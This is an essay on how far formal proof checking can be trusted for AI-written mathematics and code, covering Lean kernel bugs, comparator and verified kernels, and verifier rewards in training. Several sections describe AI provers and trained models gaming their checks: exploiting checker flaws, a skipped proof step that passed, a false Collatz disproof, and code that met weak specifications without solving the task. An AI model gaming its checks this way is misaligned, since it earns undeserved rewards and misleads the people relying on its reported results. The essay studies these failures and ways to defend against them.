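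Translations have improved rapidly. GPT-5.2 accepted 21% of its own translations when it had one attempt, no tools and no other judge. When it could search for definitions and use Lean's error messages, 87.2% of its translations compiled, but the two judges together accepted only 57.7%. Lean's feedback produced most of the increase in compiling translations, but the judges rejected nearly half of those added translations. As with the students' proofs, a system that repairs code until it compiles can change the code's meaning.

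GPT-5.2, again the only judge, accepted 83% of the translations from each of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, after one attempt. It rejected 54 of the two models' compiling translations, but in a further review, only four of these rejections were attributed to the translation. Most were GPT-5.2's own mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two models that carried out this review, so it was partly reviewing its own work, although its verdicts had matched human ones well on earlier translations.

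These figures give a rough estimate of the current error rate. The two models produced about 430 translations that compiled. If every accepted translation was faithful, about 1% were wrong. If GPT-5.2 alone accepted unfaithful translations as often as the two judges did in the sample of 59, about 5% were wrong. Textbook statements are also easier to translate than statements in research papers, which depend on long chains of definitions.

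*Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the error rate on 20 complete research papers in mathematical optimisation. The system used separate AI agents to translate statements, check their meaning and write proofs. If an agent repeatedly failed to prove a statement, the system could add an assumption that seemed to be missing. Sometimes this was right, because the paper had made the assumption elsewhere. In other cases the system assumed a key fact that it was supposed to prove. Two experts therefore compared the statements with each paper after the proofs were finished.

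The experts found 473 of 494 items faithful, or 95.7%. The other 21 were all in code that compiled and had no gaps in its proofs. Thirteen of the 20 papers had no errors, compared with about a third expected if errors had occurred independently at this rate. The errors were concentrated in a few papers, including one with six unfaithful items out of 24, so a random sample of statements could easily miss a badly translated paper.

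## Whether the proof checker can be trusted when a model is rewarded for passing it

Even when a formal statement is faithful, a model can earn an undeserved reward if Lean accepts a bad proof of it. A checker is sound if it never accepts a proof of a false statement. People writing proofs seldom stumble on a soundness flaw, because they are trying to prove the theorem. Reinforcement learning makes any output that passes more likely, including one that passes only because of a flaw in the checker. Lean's creator, de Moura, quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that "reinforcement learning is just so good at finding these backdoors".

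Some gaps in a proof checker would let a model prove anything. In Lean, `False` is a proposition that has no proof, and every other statement follows from it. A few lines that make the kernel accept a proof of `False` would earn the reward on every theorem in the training set, whereas a genuine proof helps only with similar theorems. Suppose a model proves a typical theorem once in 900 attempts and finds this exploit once in 100,000. When the exploit first works, it will probably be the only success in its group of attempts, so training will reinforce it strongly and make it more likely on all the other theorems too. This means it can become more common than genuine proofs even though it started out more than a hundred times rarer.

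### A skipped step that passed

A milder gap turned up in 2025 in a published proof by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which the pseudonymous Lean user GasStationManager (2025) examined in *A more robust RL pipeline?*. The theorem states that if $n$ non-negative numbers multiply to 1, their sum is at least $n$. At a crucial step, the model wrote `apply?`, which makes Lean search its library for a theorem that might help but proves nothing by itself. The proof passed anyway. Jason Rute, another participant in the discussion, attributed this to the software around the kernel. He explained that Lean could drop a theorem before it reached the kernel, which then reported no errors because it had nothing to check.

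The skipped step was supposed to be a standard inequality between two kinds of average, but as written it was false. It contained $1/m$ for a whole number $m$, which Lean rounds down, so $1/2$ becomes 0. For two numbers, the step therefore claimed that their mean is at least their product to the power 0, which is 1, and this is false when both numbers are 0. The theorem itself is true, so looking for false theorems among the model's results would not have revealed the fault.

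GasStationManager points out that developers had trained such provers with the checker's verdict as the reward, so exploiting the gap probably earned reward in training as well. Rute expected these problems to become uncommon once researchers adopted stricter tools, unless a model did something as clever as finding an error in the kernel. In December 2025, Rute (2025) still described AI exploits of Lean's quirks as rare. As late as May 2026, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) wrote of their system for verifying cryptographic software that the kernel checks every proof, "so AI output cannot compromise soundness".

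### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Two months later, AI systems were finding errors in the kernel. On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers fixed an error that let hostile code running alongside the kernel make the kernel accept any statement as proved. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin with finding it, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false. The proof had no missing steps, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda, a checker Chris Bailey had written independently, accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the argument to a short proof of `False` and reported it. The developers had a fix ready within an hour.

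*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof relied on two unrelated errors. The official kernel did not check part of a certain kind of definition. Nanoda checked that part but left out a different check, so it wrongly accepted the expression that the official kernel never inspected. Nanoda's error had been public and fixed for about a week, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who works at the organisation that develops Lean, suggests that models had simply become strong enough to find the kernel error.

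De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, since getting a false proof past both kernels took two distinct errors. This is a good argument about accidents, because an honest mistake is unlikely to hit a flaw in both programs. It is weaker in training, because a reward that requires both checkers to accept reinforces the rare outputs that exploit flaws in both. The checkers must also be truly independent. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same error as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the design.

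De Moura also stresses that the error was in the kernel's code, not in Lean's logic. The logic's rules already forbade the definition in Kumar's proof, but the kernel failed to apply them. Programmers can fix such an error by adding the missing check. If the rules themselves allowed a contradiction, even a correct kernel would accept a proof of `False`, and logicians would have to change the rules.

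Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to find more programming mistakes in the kernel. Lean's developers fixed them all and published a second postmortem on 24 August about the hunt for soundness bugs. Openwall (2026), a computer security site, quotes de Moura as saying that "this is going to keep happening."

Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, thinks Lean's design makes such errors more likely. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he objects that Lean's kernel has to handle complicated kinds of definition directly. Isabelle builds them from a few basic rules, using code outside the kernel, where a mistake can't produce a contradiction. He also says he knows of no case where an independent checker caught a soundness error that a kernel had missed.

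Two days after Paulson wrote this, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught every mistake Selsam found. The mistakes came from a deliberate search, not from a false proof in circulation, but nanoda's catching them is good evidence that a second checker helps. It doesn't answer Paulson's point that a smaller kernel has fewer places for an error. Lean's developers seem to accept some of that point, because they are now simplifying the official kernel and working on smaller ones.

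Code outside the kernel can mislead users too. In September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) showed Lean 4.33.1 displaying the blue check marks of a finished proof beside a few lines of nonsense. The error was in a function that handles text. Ilunga's company, Trail of Bits, found it while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

### Checking a proof out of its author's reach

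A Lean file is a program, and building it can run code that its author wrote. That code can interfere with the proof check or with the rest of the computer. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore separates honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to deceive the user. It classifies all unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious and recommends checking them with comparator, the program that Anthropic and Buzzard used on the Fermat proof.

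Comparator starts from a file in which a trusted person has written the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. It builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, and exports every definition, statement and finished proof as plain data that contains no code to run. Outside the sandbox, comparator passes this export to one or more kernels. It also confirms that the theorem matches the one in the trusted file and that the proof uses only permitted axioms, normally Lean's three standard ones.

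In October 2026, Lean's developers added kernels that come with a proof of their own reliability. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one of them, con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's close supervision. The proof translates Lean's logic into set theory. Each type becomes a set, and each object of that type becomes a member of the set. A proposition is a type whose objects are its proofs, so a proposition with a proof becomes a set with at least one member, while `False` becomes the empty set. Claude proved that the translation works for every collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts. If con-leche accepted a proof of `False`, the empty set would have a member, which is impossible.

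This argument assumes that the set theory is consistent, because a contradictory one would prove anything, including that con-leche is reliable. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that a consistent theory strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

Lean's logic is known to be consistent exactly when a particular set theory is. That theory is ZFC, the standard axioms for sets, plus an axiom that there are infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals", which are infinite sizes so large that ZFC can't prove they exist. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Lorenzo Bresolin and Mamino (2026) prove that Lean's logic and this set theory also prove the same statements in second-order arithmetic, which covers whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. The Collatz conjecture is such a statement, so Lean's kernel, if correct, would accept a disproof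 of it only if it can also be disproved in this set theory.

The official kernel checked the consistency proof, so a kernel error could in principle have let a mistake through. The proof also covers only con-leche's source code, not the compiler that turns it into a running program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and proved that this version, con-ron, follows the same checking method. A compiler error is unlikely to affect both versions in the same way. Con-leche is still fast, checking all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

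The new command `lake check --paranoid` runs a proof through all these kernels. Developers can also test a kernel in the Lean Kernel Arena, which ranks checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept. Its tests now include the trick from the Collatz proof.

### Four questions about the Riemann hypothesis

In November, Buzzard used his Xena post to set out four questions that people should ask before they believe a theorem because of its Lean code, especially if an AI system wrote the code:

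1. Does the formal statement match the one in ordinary language?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit an error in the official kernel?

The second question can be harder to answer than it sounds. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on the Fermat proof, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores. Asking the third guards against code that shows the reader one theorem but proves another, or that adds an axiom to make the proof easy.

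Most problems may lie outside the fourth question, even though it sounds the most alarming. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports on the 26 Lean files behind a website that AI agents write. Thirteen statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved, and two files didn't compile in the latest version of Lean. After repairs, every kernel accepted all 26. This evidence comes from one site's check of its own work, and its agents had been under no pressure to fool a kernel.

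A much larger test came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that it came without a paper. Mathematicians had a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean, so confidence in the result had to come from the code. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four questions and certified the proof.

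The statement was the easy part, because Mathlib already contained one that experts in Lean and number theory had checked. It says that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number $s$, then

$$\operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac12 \quad \text{unless } s = 1 \text{ or } s \in \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\}$$

The negative even numbers are the already known zeros of the zeta function. The number 1 is an exception because the function is undefined there and Lean assigns it a default value. These definitions don't depend on thousands of lines of new code, unlike those behind the classification of finite simple groups.

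Dozens of people compiled the library and produced the same export. Alpöge had built it with Lean 4.33.1, a version in which Ilunga had made a false proof look finished, so a successful build alone would not have shown that the proof was valid. For the third question, volunteers wrote a file that contained the statement and imported only Mathlib. Comparator and a similar feature of con-leche both confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement.

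Several kernels then checked the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives details of many of these runs. The table compares them with the same checkers' results on the false Collatz proof.

| Kernel | False Collatz proof, July | Riemann hypothesis proof, November |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | accepted it | accepted it |
| nanoda | an outdated version accepted it | accepted it in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads |
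| lean4lean | had the same error as the official kernel | accepted all 175,187 files, five after a higher time limit |
| con-leche | not yet shipped with Lean | accepted it in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads |
| con-ron | not yet shipped with Lean | accepted it |

The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean at first declined to give a verdict because they didn't support one kind of definition in the proof. A newer version of con-leche supported it. A checker should decline when it can't handle something. In July, the official kernel did the opposite and accepted a part that it hadn't checked.

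Together, these checks are very strong evidence that the proof is valid. To get a false proof through, Alpöge's agents would have had to make separately coded kernels accept it, using only inert data. Two of those kernels come with consistency proofs.

### Guards inside a training run

A training run requires checking millions of proofs, so developers can't give each attempt the scrutiny that the Riemann proof received. Rute proposed using a fast checker for rewards and a stricter one for published results. This protects readers of the results, but if the fast checker has a gap that the strict one lacks, a model can waste weeks of training learning to exploit it before the strict checker is run. Developers would find the gap sooner if they regularly ran the strict checker on a sample of rewarded proofs.

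When Mistral AI trained Leanstral to complete partial proofs, it used a modified version of SafeVerify as the final check. According to the Lean package index Reservoir, SafeVerify passes the reference file and the submitted file through the kernel again. It makes its other comparisons only on the kernel's output, so tampering with Lean's memory during the build doesn't affect them. This would also expose a theorem that Lean had silently dropped, because the submitted file would lack it. For Leanstral's training on single theorems, Mistral AI describes success simply as a proof that compiles.

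As GasStationManager suggests, developers can also add "canaries", statements known to be false, to the training set. If the checker accepts a proof of one, it must have a flaw. Suppose 1% of the statements are canaries and a model uses a trick to get fake proofs accepted equally often on all statements. On average, 99 fake proofs will earn a reward before the model submits one for a canary. That is few enough for developers to stop the run and return to an earlier copy of the model, if they have kept one.

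The canaries have two weaknesses. Rute doubts that a language model will try to prove something obviously false, so the canaries have to look plausible. And if developers discard every model that a canary exposes, they may select for models that cheat only on true statements. The statement that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved by skipping a step was true.

A variant is to include both a statement and its negation, and flag any case where the model proves both. AlphaProof and Leanstral already try to prove or disprove each statement, so this test would take almost no extra work. It would catch a trick that proves `False`, provided the model used the trick on both the statement and its negation.

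The kernel errors that de Moura describes in his August postmortem could be reached only through metaprogramming, code that builds Lean definitions and proofs automatically. De Moura opposes restricting metaprogramming in Lean itself, because an attacker could bypass the restriction by writing Lean's compiled files directly, so the kernel has to reject bad input wherever it comes from. In a training run, a developer could still make tricks rarer by rejecting attempts that contain such code, but this would also exclude some legitimate proof methods.

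### Compared with graders and unit tests

Learned graders make more mistakes than Lean, but they can catch some that Lean misses. GasStationManager gave the proof with the skipped step to two models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, neither of which had access to Lean. Both noticed that `apply?` proved nothing, which the proof checker had missed. But o3 also reported errors that didn't exist, and Opus 4 overlooked the rounding of $1/m$. Both then rejected a valid proof that exactly 11 whole numbers below 1,000 have three divisors. A grader like this could flag suspicious proofs for a closer look, but a model that had to satisfy it would lose rewards for correct work.

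A bug in the kernel is also easier to repair than a bias in a grader. Anyone can run Gopinathan's short proof of `False` and see that the kernel is wrong. A programmer can then add the missing check, and anyone can recheck old proofs. A grader that is too generous to confident writing has no faulty line of code to correct, so its developers have to collect new examples and retrain it, and they can't be sure that the bias is gone.

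Unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers, leave room for cheating even when the testing software is perfect. For example, the claim that $n^2 + n + 41$ is prime for every whole number $n \geq 0$ passes all 40 tests from $n = 0$ to $n = 39$, but fails at $n = 40$, where the value is $1681 = 41^2$. A model rewarded for passing those 40 tests would get full reward for a false claim. Lean would reject every proof of it unless the checker had an error.

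A kernel error can do more damage than a biased grader, since one trick can work on every theorem. It is also more likely to be noticed, because the pass rate would jump and the model would start to "prove" open problems. The worst case is a model that uses the trick only on hard theorems that are true, because its successes would look like progress. I know of no evidence that a prover has done this with a kernel error, and checking exported proofs with several up-to-date kernels makes it much harder. In this respect, a reward from Lean is clearly safer than one from a grader or a set of tests.

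### What people still have to trust

Even with comparator and several kernels, a false result could look proved if part of the trusted base fails. The Lean Language Reference lists this base as Lean's logic, comparator's own code, the sandbox, the trusted statement of the theorem, and the assumption that no error affects all the kernels at once. Verified kernels reduce the risk of such a shared error and replace trust in Lean's logic with trust in set theory. They don't help if the sandbox fails before the proof is exported or if the user states the wrong theorem.

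Some proofs also rely on the compiler being correct, because they use the `native_decide` command, which runs a compiled program and accepts its answer. GasStationManager found the command in 11 published solutions by another prover, Kimina. The one solution that GasStationManager examined with o3's help used it only to count the members of a small set. A developer who allows the command in training also rewards the model for any proof that passes because of a compiler error.

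Proof size is becoming a practical limit. The exported Riemann proof is 62 gigabytes, and Sutherland recommends about 100 gigabytes of memory to check it with comparator. One Lean project already has more than 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of over a billion. De Moura says the present way of running external kernels won't work at that scale. He wants more compact exports and kernels that recheck only what has changed. Until those exist, independent checking will be most difficult for the largest AI-written proofs.

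## How far formal checking reaches into software and written rules

A reliable checker helps only with claims that people can write as formal statements. Outside mathematics, software is the largest source of such claims, because a program is already written in an exact language and its behaviour follows from its text.

Proving a program correct takes a specification, which sets out what the program must do, the code itself, and a proof that the code meets the specification for every possible input. Here is a sorting function in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

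```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The `ensures` line is a postcondition, a requirement on the result. It requires that no item in the output `b` be larger than a later one. The code always returns an empty list, and Dafny accepts it because an empty list has no items out of order.

This sorting specification doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input. If it required only the same length, a list of zeros would pass. If it also required the same values, the function could still turn 3, 1, 1 into 1, 3, 3. The line `ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)` rules out both errors by requiring each value to occur as often in the output as in the input.

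Dafny now rejects the empty list, but it may also reject a correct sorting program, because most programs contain loops and Dafny can't try every number of repetitions. The programmer has to supply a loop invariant, a fact that holds before the loop and after each pass through it. For example, a function might look for a value `x` in a list, one position at a time. Its invariant is that no item before position `i` equals `x`. This holds at the start, when there are no earlier items. If it holds before a pass and item `i` isn't `x`, it still holds after `i` goes up by one. So if the loop reaches the end of a list of any length, `x` isn't in the list.

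Dafny turns each of these steps into a logical formula and passes it to an SMT solver, a program that settles many such formulas automatically. Verus does the same for programs written in Rust. In Lean, the author usually has to write more of the proof.

### What models can prove about code

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) define "vericoding" as writing code and its proof from a formal specification. They collected 12,504 specifications from existing benchmarks, programming exercises and the documentation of mathematical software, and had language models translate many of them between Dafny, Verus and Lean. They then gave each of nine models five attempts on most tasks, showing it the verifier's error messages after each failure.

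| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Best single model | 172 tasks translated into all three languages, any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82.2% | 67.5% | 95.9% |
| Rust, with Verus | 44.3% | 30.9% | 77.9% |
| Lean | 26.8% | 17.9% | 44.2% |

The figures of 82%, 44% and 27% pool the successes of all nine models, so no single model did that well. The last column shows that the gap between languages isn't just due to harder tasks in Lean. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that models had seen mostly mathematics in Lean, and that Lean users normally get far more feedback than five error reports. In a sample of successful solutions they inspected, about 9% had specifications that were too weak, like the sorting example, and another 15% had poor translations.

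In *VERINA*, Ye et al. (2026) report that OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks in one try but completed only 4.9% of the proofs.

These figures are now out of date. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, repeated the original procedure on 423 of the benchmark's Lean tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of them without reasoning before it answered. With reasoning, Mathlib search, a memory of its earlier attempts and ten calls, it solved 60.3%, and with 50 calls it solved 95.0%. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that agents solved all 100 tasks in another Lean test under that test's rules, though only 89 to 96 of the solutions avoided axioms that a stricter check forbids.

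Benchmarks are now often less reliable than the models they test. CLEVER is a set of 161 Lean tasks in which a model must write the specification as well as the program. The model works from an English description and must prove its specification equivalent to a reference version. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had AI agents audit the benchmark. The agents found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 tasks, and CLEVER's creators accepted every finding. By the agents' own judgement, Claude wrote defensible specifications for 159 tasks, but it could prove only 67 equivalent to the reference. On tasks with sound premises, the best agents wrote a program and proved it correct up to 96.2% of the time, whereas only one of the 161 tasks was solved in the original evaluation.

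### Rewards from a program verifier

A weak specification does more harm in training than in a benchmark. Tan used reinforcement learning to train a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming exercises in Dafny, and its average reward on new exercises rose from 2.2% of the maximum to 58.1%. Much of that gain came from code that met the specification without solving the exercise. One exercise required only that the result not be negative, so the model returned 0. Another specification included a function that computed the answer, and the model called it. De Moura's claim in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that "A proof cannot be gamed" holds for a fixed specification that captures what people want, but Tan's model exploited specifications that didn't.

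Tan then had Claude rate the 2,334 Dafny tasks in Bursuc and colleagues' benchmark, and kept 1,149. With the same kind of training, a model reached 24.7% on these tasks, then fell back to 9.7%. A larger model that could try four times, reading Dafny's messages between tries, improved from 5.4% to 31.1%. Of the 90 successes in the logs, 87 came on the first try, so the model had learned to write better first drafts but had barely learned to repair them.

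Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, got much better results by giving partial credit. A verifier reduces a program to many small proof obligations and reports which ones failed. Ma and colleagues sort them into five categories, such as postconditions and loop invariants, and compute

$$\Omega = \frac{\sum_c w_c r_c}{\sum_c w_c}$$

where $r_c$ is the share of category $c$ that the program satisfies and $w_c$ is the category's weight. They fix the list of obligations in advance, so a model can't raise its score by adding easy ones. The score for a submission is $\Omega$, plus 2 if the program passes completely, minus 1 if the model changed the specification, and minus 3 if it told the verifier to assume something it should have proved. A submission with either kind of cheating can't earn the bonus.

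For the sorting function, if the two postconditions are the only obligations that count, the scores are:

| What the model submits | Score |
|---|---|
| A correct sort with a complete proof | 3 |
| The empty list | 0.5 |
| A correct sort without loop invariants, so that neither postcondition goes through | 0 |
| The empty list, with the second postcondition deleted | 0 |
| The empty list, with an instruction to assume the second postcondition | −2 |

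Cheating never scores higher than an honest failure. But a program that returns an empty list scores higher than a correct sort that lacks its invariants, when it should score lower. Ma and colleagues partly fix this by training a second model only to write invariants and similar annotations, freezing it, and using it to redo the annotations in each submission. The first model gets the higher of the two scores, so a correct sort submitted without invariants can still earn 3.

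They trained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters and tested it on Dafny programs it hadn't seen:

| Training | Programs verified |
|---|---|
| None | 66.1% |
| Imitating reference proofs | 53.2% |
| Reward of 1 for a verified program, otherwise 0 | 71.0% |
| Partial credit | 93.5% |

This is some of the best evidence that a checker is worth using during training. The untrained model could also consult the verifier for up to 20 turns per program, so access to the tool doesn't explain the difference. Partial credit made little difference when the code was given and the model only had to complete the proof (76.7%, compared with 75.2% for the all-or-nothing reward). It helped more when the model had to write both the code and the proof, probably because whole groups of attempts failed and an all-or-nothing reward then gave the model nothing to learn from.

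The figures somewhat overstate performance, because Ma and colleagues report whichever version of each trained model did best on the test programs. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 97.6% on the same task without this training. The skill partly carried over to Rust programs with Verus, where the score of the model trained on Dafny rose from 17.2% to 36.6%, although it had practised with neither Rust nor Verus. In a further experiment, a model learned to fix real faults in Python projects while proving a small model of the required behaviour, and the share of faults it fixed rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. The reward also included the projects' own tests, so the gain can't be attributed to the proofs alone.

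The check for altered specifications protects only the specification's text, so it would not have helped with Tan's exercise in which 0 was an acceptable answer.

### A compression library with a proof

The programs in these tests are mostly short. Zlib, a widely used compression library written in C, is a better test of the method's reach. De Moura describes how Kim Morrison, a colleague at the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude convert zlib to Lean with little guidance. Claude wrote a readable Lean version called lean-zip, ran it on the library's existing tests, and proved its main properties. It then started on a faster version, with a proof that the two behave alike. According to the conference website AI Engineer, the conversion took about a week and 32,000 lines of proof.

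In ordinary notation, the main theorem is

$$\text{decompress}(\text{compress}(d, \ell)) = d$$

for data $d$ and every compression level $\ell$. Compressing the data and then decompressing it therefore always returns the original. The data must be smaller than one gibibyte, a limit that de Moura attributes to how Claude built the proof.

The lean-zip theorem is impressive, but it leaves a lot unproved. It would hold even if the compressor and decompressor both returned their input unchanged, so it doesn't show that lean-zip makes files smaller. It also covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, whereas a real decompressor has to handle files from other programs, including damaged and malicious ones. The evidence that lean-zip agrees with the original zlib comes from ordinary tests rather than the proof.

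*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how the blogger kirancodes removed the theorems and documentation from lean-zip in April 2026 and had Claude attack the remaining code. Claude used fuzzing, running the program on huge numbers of altered inputs to see whether it failed. It found two faults in more than 105 million runs over about 19 hours.

One bug was in `Archive.lean`, the part that opens ZIP archives. Nobody had proved anything about this part. The code read the size of the compressed data from the archive's header and tried to allocate that much memory without checking it against the file's size. A 156-byte archive whose header listed a size in exabytes therefore made the program crash.

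The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store $n$ bytes, the runtime reserves $n + 24$, with the extra 24 for bookkeeping. It keeps sizes as 64-bit numbers, which start again from 0 after $2^{64}-1$, so if $n$ is $2^{64}-1$, the sum comes out as 23. The runtime reserved 23 bytes and then read the file into them, overwriting whatever came next in memory. Attackers can often exploit this kind of bug. It affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time, and a proof about lean-zip couldn't have revealed it, because such proofs assume the runtime is correct.

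The search found no memory faults in lean-zip's own code, while zlib's *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library* lists several recent repairs to functions in the C version that could read or write outside their memory. I think this difference comes mainly from the Lean language rather than the proofs, because the archive code had no theorems and its only fault was requesting too much memory. Fuzzing of this kind also detects crashes and memory errors, so it hardly tests the main theorem's guarantee that the right data comes back.

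Most existing software isn't written in Lean, and rewriting it would be slow. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, instead translate Rust cryptography into Lean automatically and prove theorems about the translation. People then have to trust the translator too. In their small trial, AI provers handled branching code and simple arithmetic well, but people still wrote the specifications and loop invariants. Lean FRO (2026) describes a much larger plan, Signal Shot, to verify the messaging app Signal's protocol and Rust code.

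Sometimes an existing program can take the place of a written specification. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026) describes agents that look for a faster version of a program and prove that it always gives the same result as the original. The faster version therefore also reproduces any wrong results the original gives.

### Checking answers against written rules

Company policies and regulations are in ordinary language, but many of their rules have a simple logical form. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that compares a chatbot's answers with a customer's policy. The customer uploads a document, such as a staff handbook. As AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* explains, the service breaks it into single statements and turns them into variables and rules, mostly of the form "if this, then that", in SMT-LIB, the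 standard input language for SMT solvers. Suppose the handbook says, "Full-time employees who have worked here for at least 12 months can take parental leave." The rule might be:

```
(=> (and full_time (>= months_employed 12)) can_take_leave)
```

An employee writes that she has worked full time for 14 months and asks whether she can take leave, and the chatbot says no. AWS says the service uses a description of each variable to extract its value from the question and the answer. Here it should find that `full_time` is true, `months_employed` is 14 and `can_take_leave` is false. Together, these values contradict the rule. To test whether an answer follows from the rules and the facts, a solver can add the opposite of the answer to them. If they can't all be true together, the answer follows.

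Suppose she has worked there for ten months. Most readers of the handbook would agree that the answer is no, but that doesn't follow from the rule, which covers only people with at least 12 months. A solver would find both answers consistent with the rule. To make "no" follow, somebody has to replace `=>` with `=`, so that the condition becomes necessary as well as sufficient. The handbook's wording doesn't make clear whether that was intended. As with theorems, the solver can't detect a mistranslation, and here its result depends on two translations, one of the policy and one of each conversation.

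AWS advertises one accuracy figure, "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", in *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025), but doesn't describe the test. The figure also doesn't show how many wrong answers get through, which matters more, because a service that approved everything would detect 100% of the correct ones. AWS acknowledges in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) that the results also depend on how well the customer has defined the policy.

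Research systems use similar methods. *VERAFI* (2025), a paper on AI agents in finance, traces Amazon's service to research in which language models translate policies into SMT-LIB and keep an ordinary-language version beside each rule. *SCOPE* (2026) turns a written policy into a program that combines several yes-or-no judgements, then improves it using cases with known verdicts. An AI agent studies the cases the program got wrong alongside similar ones it got right, and proposes a change meant to leave the correct results intact. The known verdicts provide an outside check on the translation, something Amazon's logical rules can't do by themselves.

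Some policies are formal from the start, such as those that determine who can open which files in a cloud system, but people still misread them. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) found that language models explain such policies fluently but reason about them imprecisely. The paper's tool, PolicySummarizer, derives an exact description of the requests a policy allows and has a language model simplify it. If the simplified version doesn't match the policy closely enough, the tool shows the exact one. With its help, people reviewing changes to policies were right 93% of the time on the hardest task, up from 39%, though this measures how well people understood the rules rather than how well a machine checked answers against them.

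All of these systems work after training. Amazon's is a filter that can also act as a tool. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* suggests using its explanations to steer a model towards an answer that fits the policy. SCOPE learns from labelled cases, but this changes only the program that applies the policy. Liao and colleagues' work on judges comes closest to training a model on written rules, but a language model produced the verdicts without a solver.

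A developer could use a solver's verdict as a reward, but the extraction step would be easy to exploit. If a chatbot replied "You may want to discuss your options with HR", the service would extract no value for `can_take_leave` and so could find no contradiction. The developer could withhold the reward unless the answer determines that variable's value. A rule that allows leave "in cases of serious hardship" is harder to handle. The solver can work out what follows if `serious_hardship` is true, but a person or a language model has to decide whether it is.

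## Scientific theories as proofs from stated assumptions

Theoretical scientists derive formulas from assumptions about nature. A proof assistant can check the derivation, much as a solver can work out what follows from `serious_hardship` without determining whether it is true. Experiments are needed to test the assumptions.

### Gas molecules on a surface

Bobbin, Sharlin and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing Chemical Physics Using the Lean Theorem Prover*, wrote several textbook derivations in Lean. They began with the Langmuir model, which predicts how much of a surface gas molecules cover at a fixed temperature. It has four assumptions:

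1. The surface has a fixed number of equivalent sites. A concentration $S$ of them is empty and a concentration $A$ holds a molecule.
2. Molecules land at the rate $k_{ad}\,p\,S$, where $p$ is the gas pressure and $k_{ad}$ is a constant.
3. Molecules leave at the rate $k_d A$, where $k_d$ is another constant.
4. The surface is in equilibrium, so the two rates are equal.

With $K = k_{ad}/k_d$, the equality of the rates gives $A = KpS$. The covered fraction of the surface is therefore

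$$\theta = \frac{A}{S+A} = \frac{KpS}{S+KpS} = \frac{Kp}{1+Kp}$$

If $K$ is 2 per bar, molecules cover two thirds of the surface at a pressure of 1 bar and eight ninths at 4 bar. In the current version of Lean, the statement could be:

```lean
theorem langmuir (p k_ad k_d S A : ℝ)
    (equilibrium : k_ad * p * S = k_d * A)
    (hk : k_d ≠ 0) (hS : S ≠ 0) :
    A / (S + A) = (k_ad / k_d) * p / (1 + (k_ad / k_d) * p) := by
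  sorry
```

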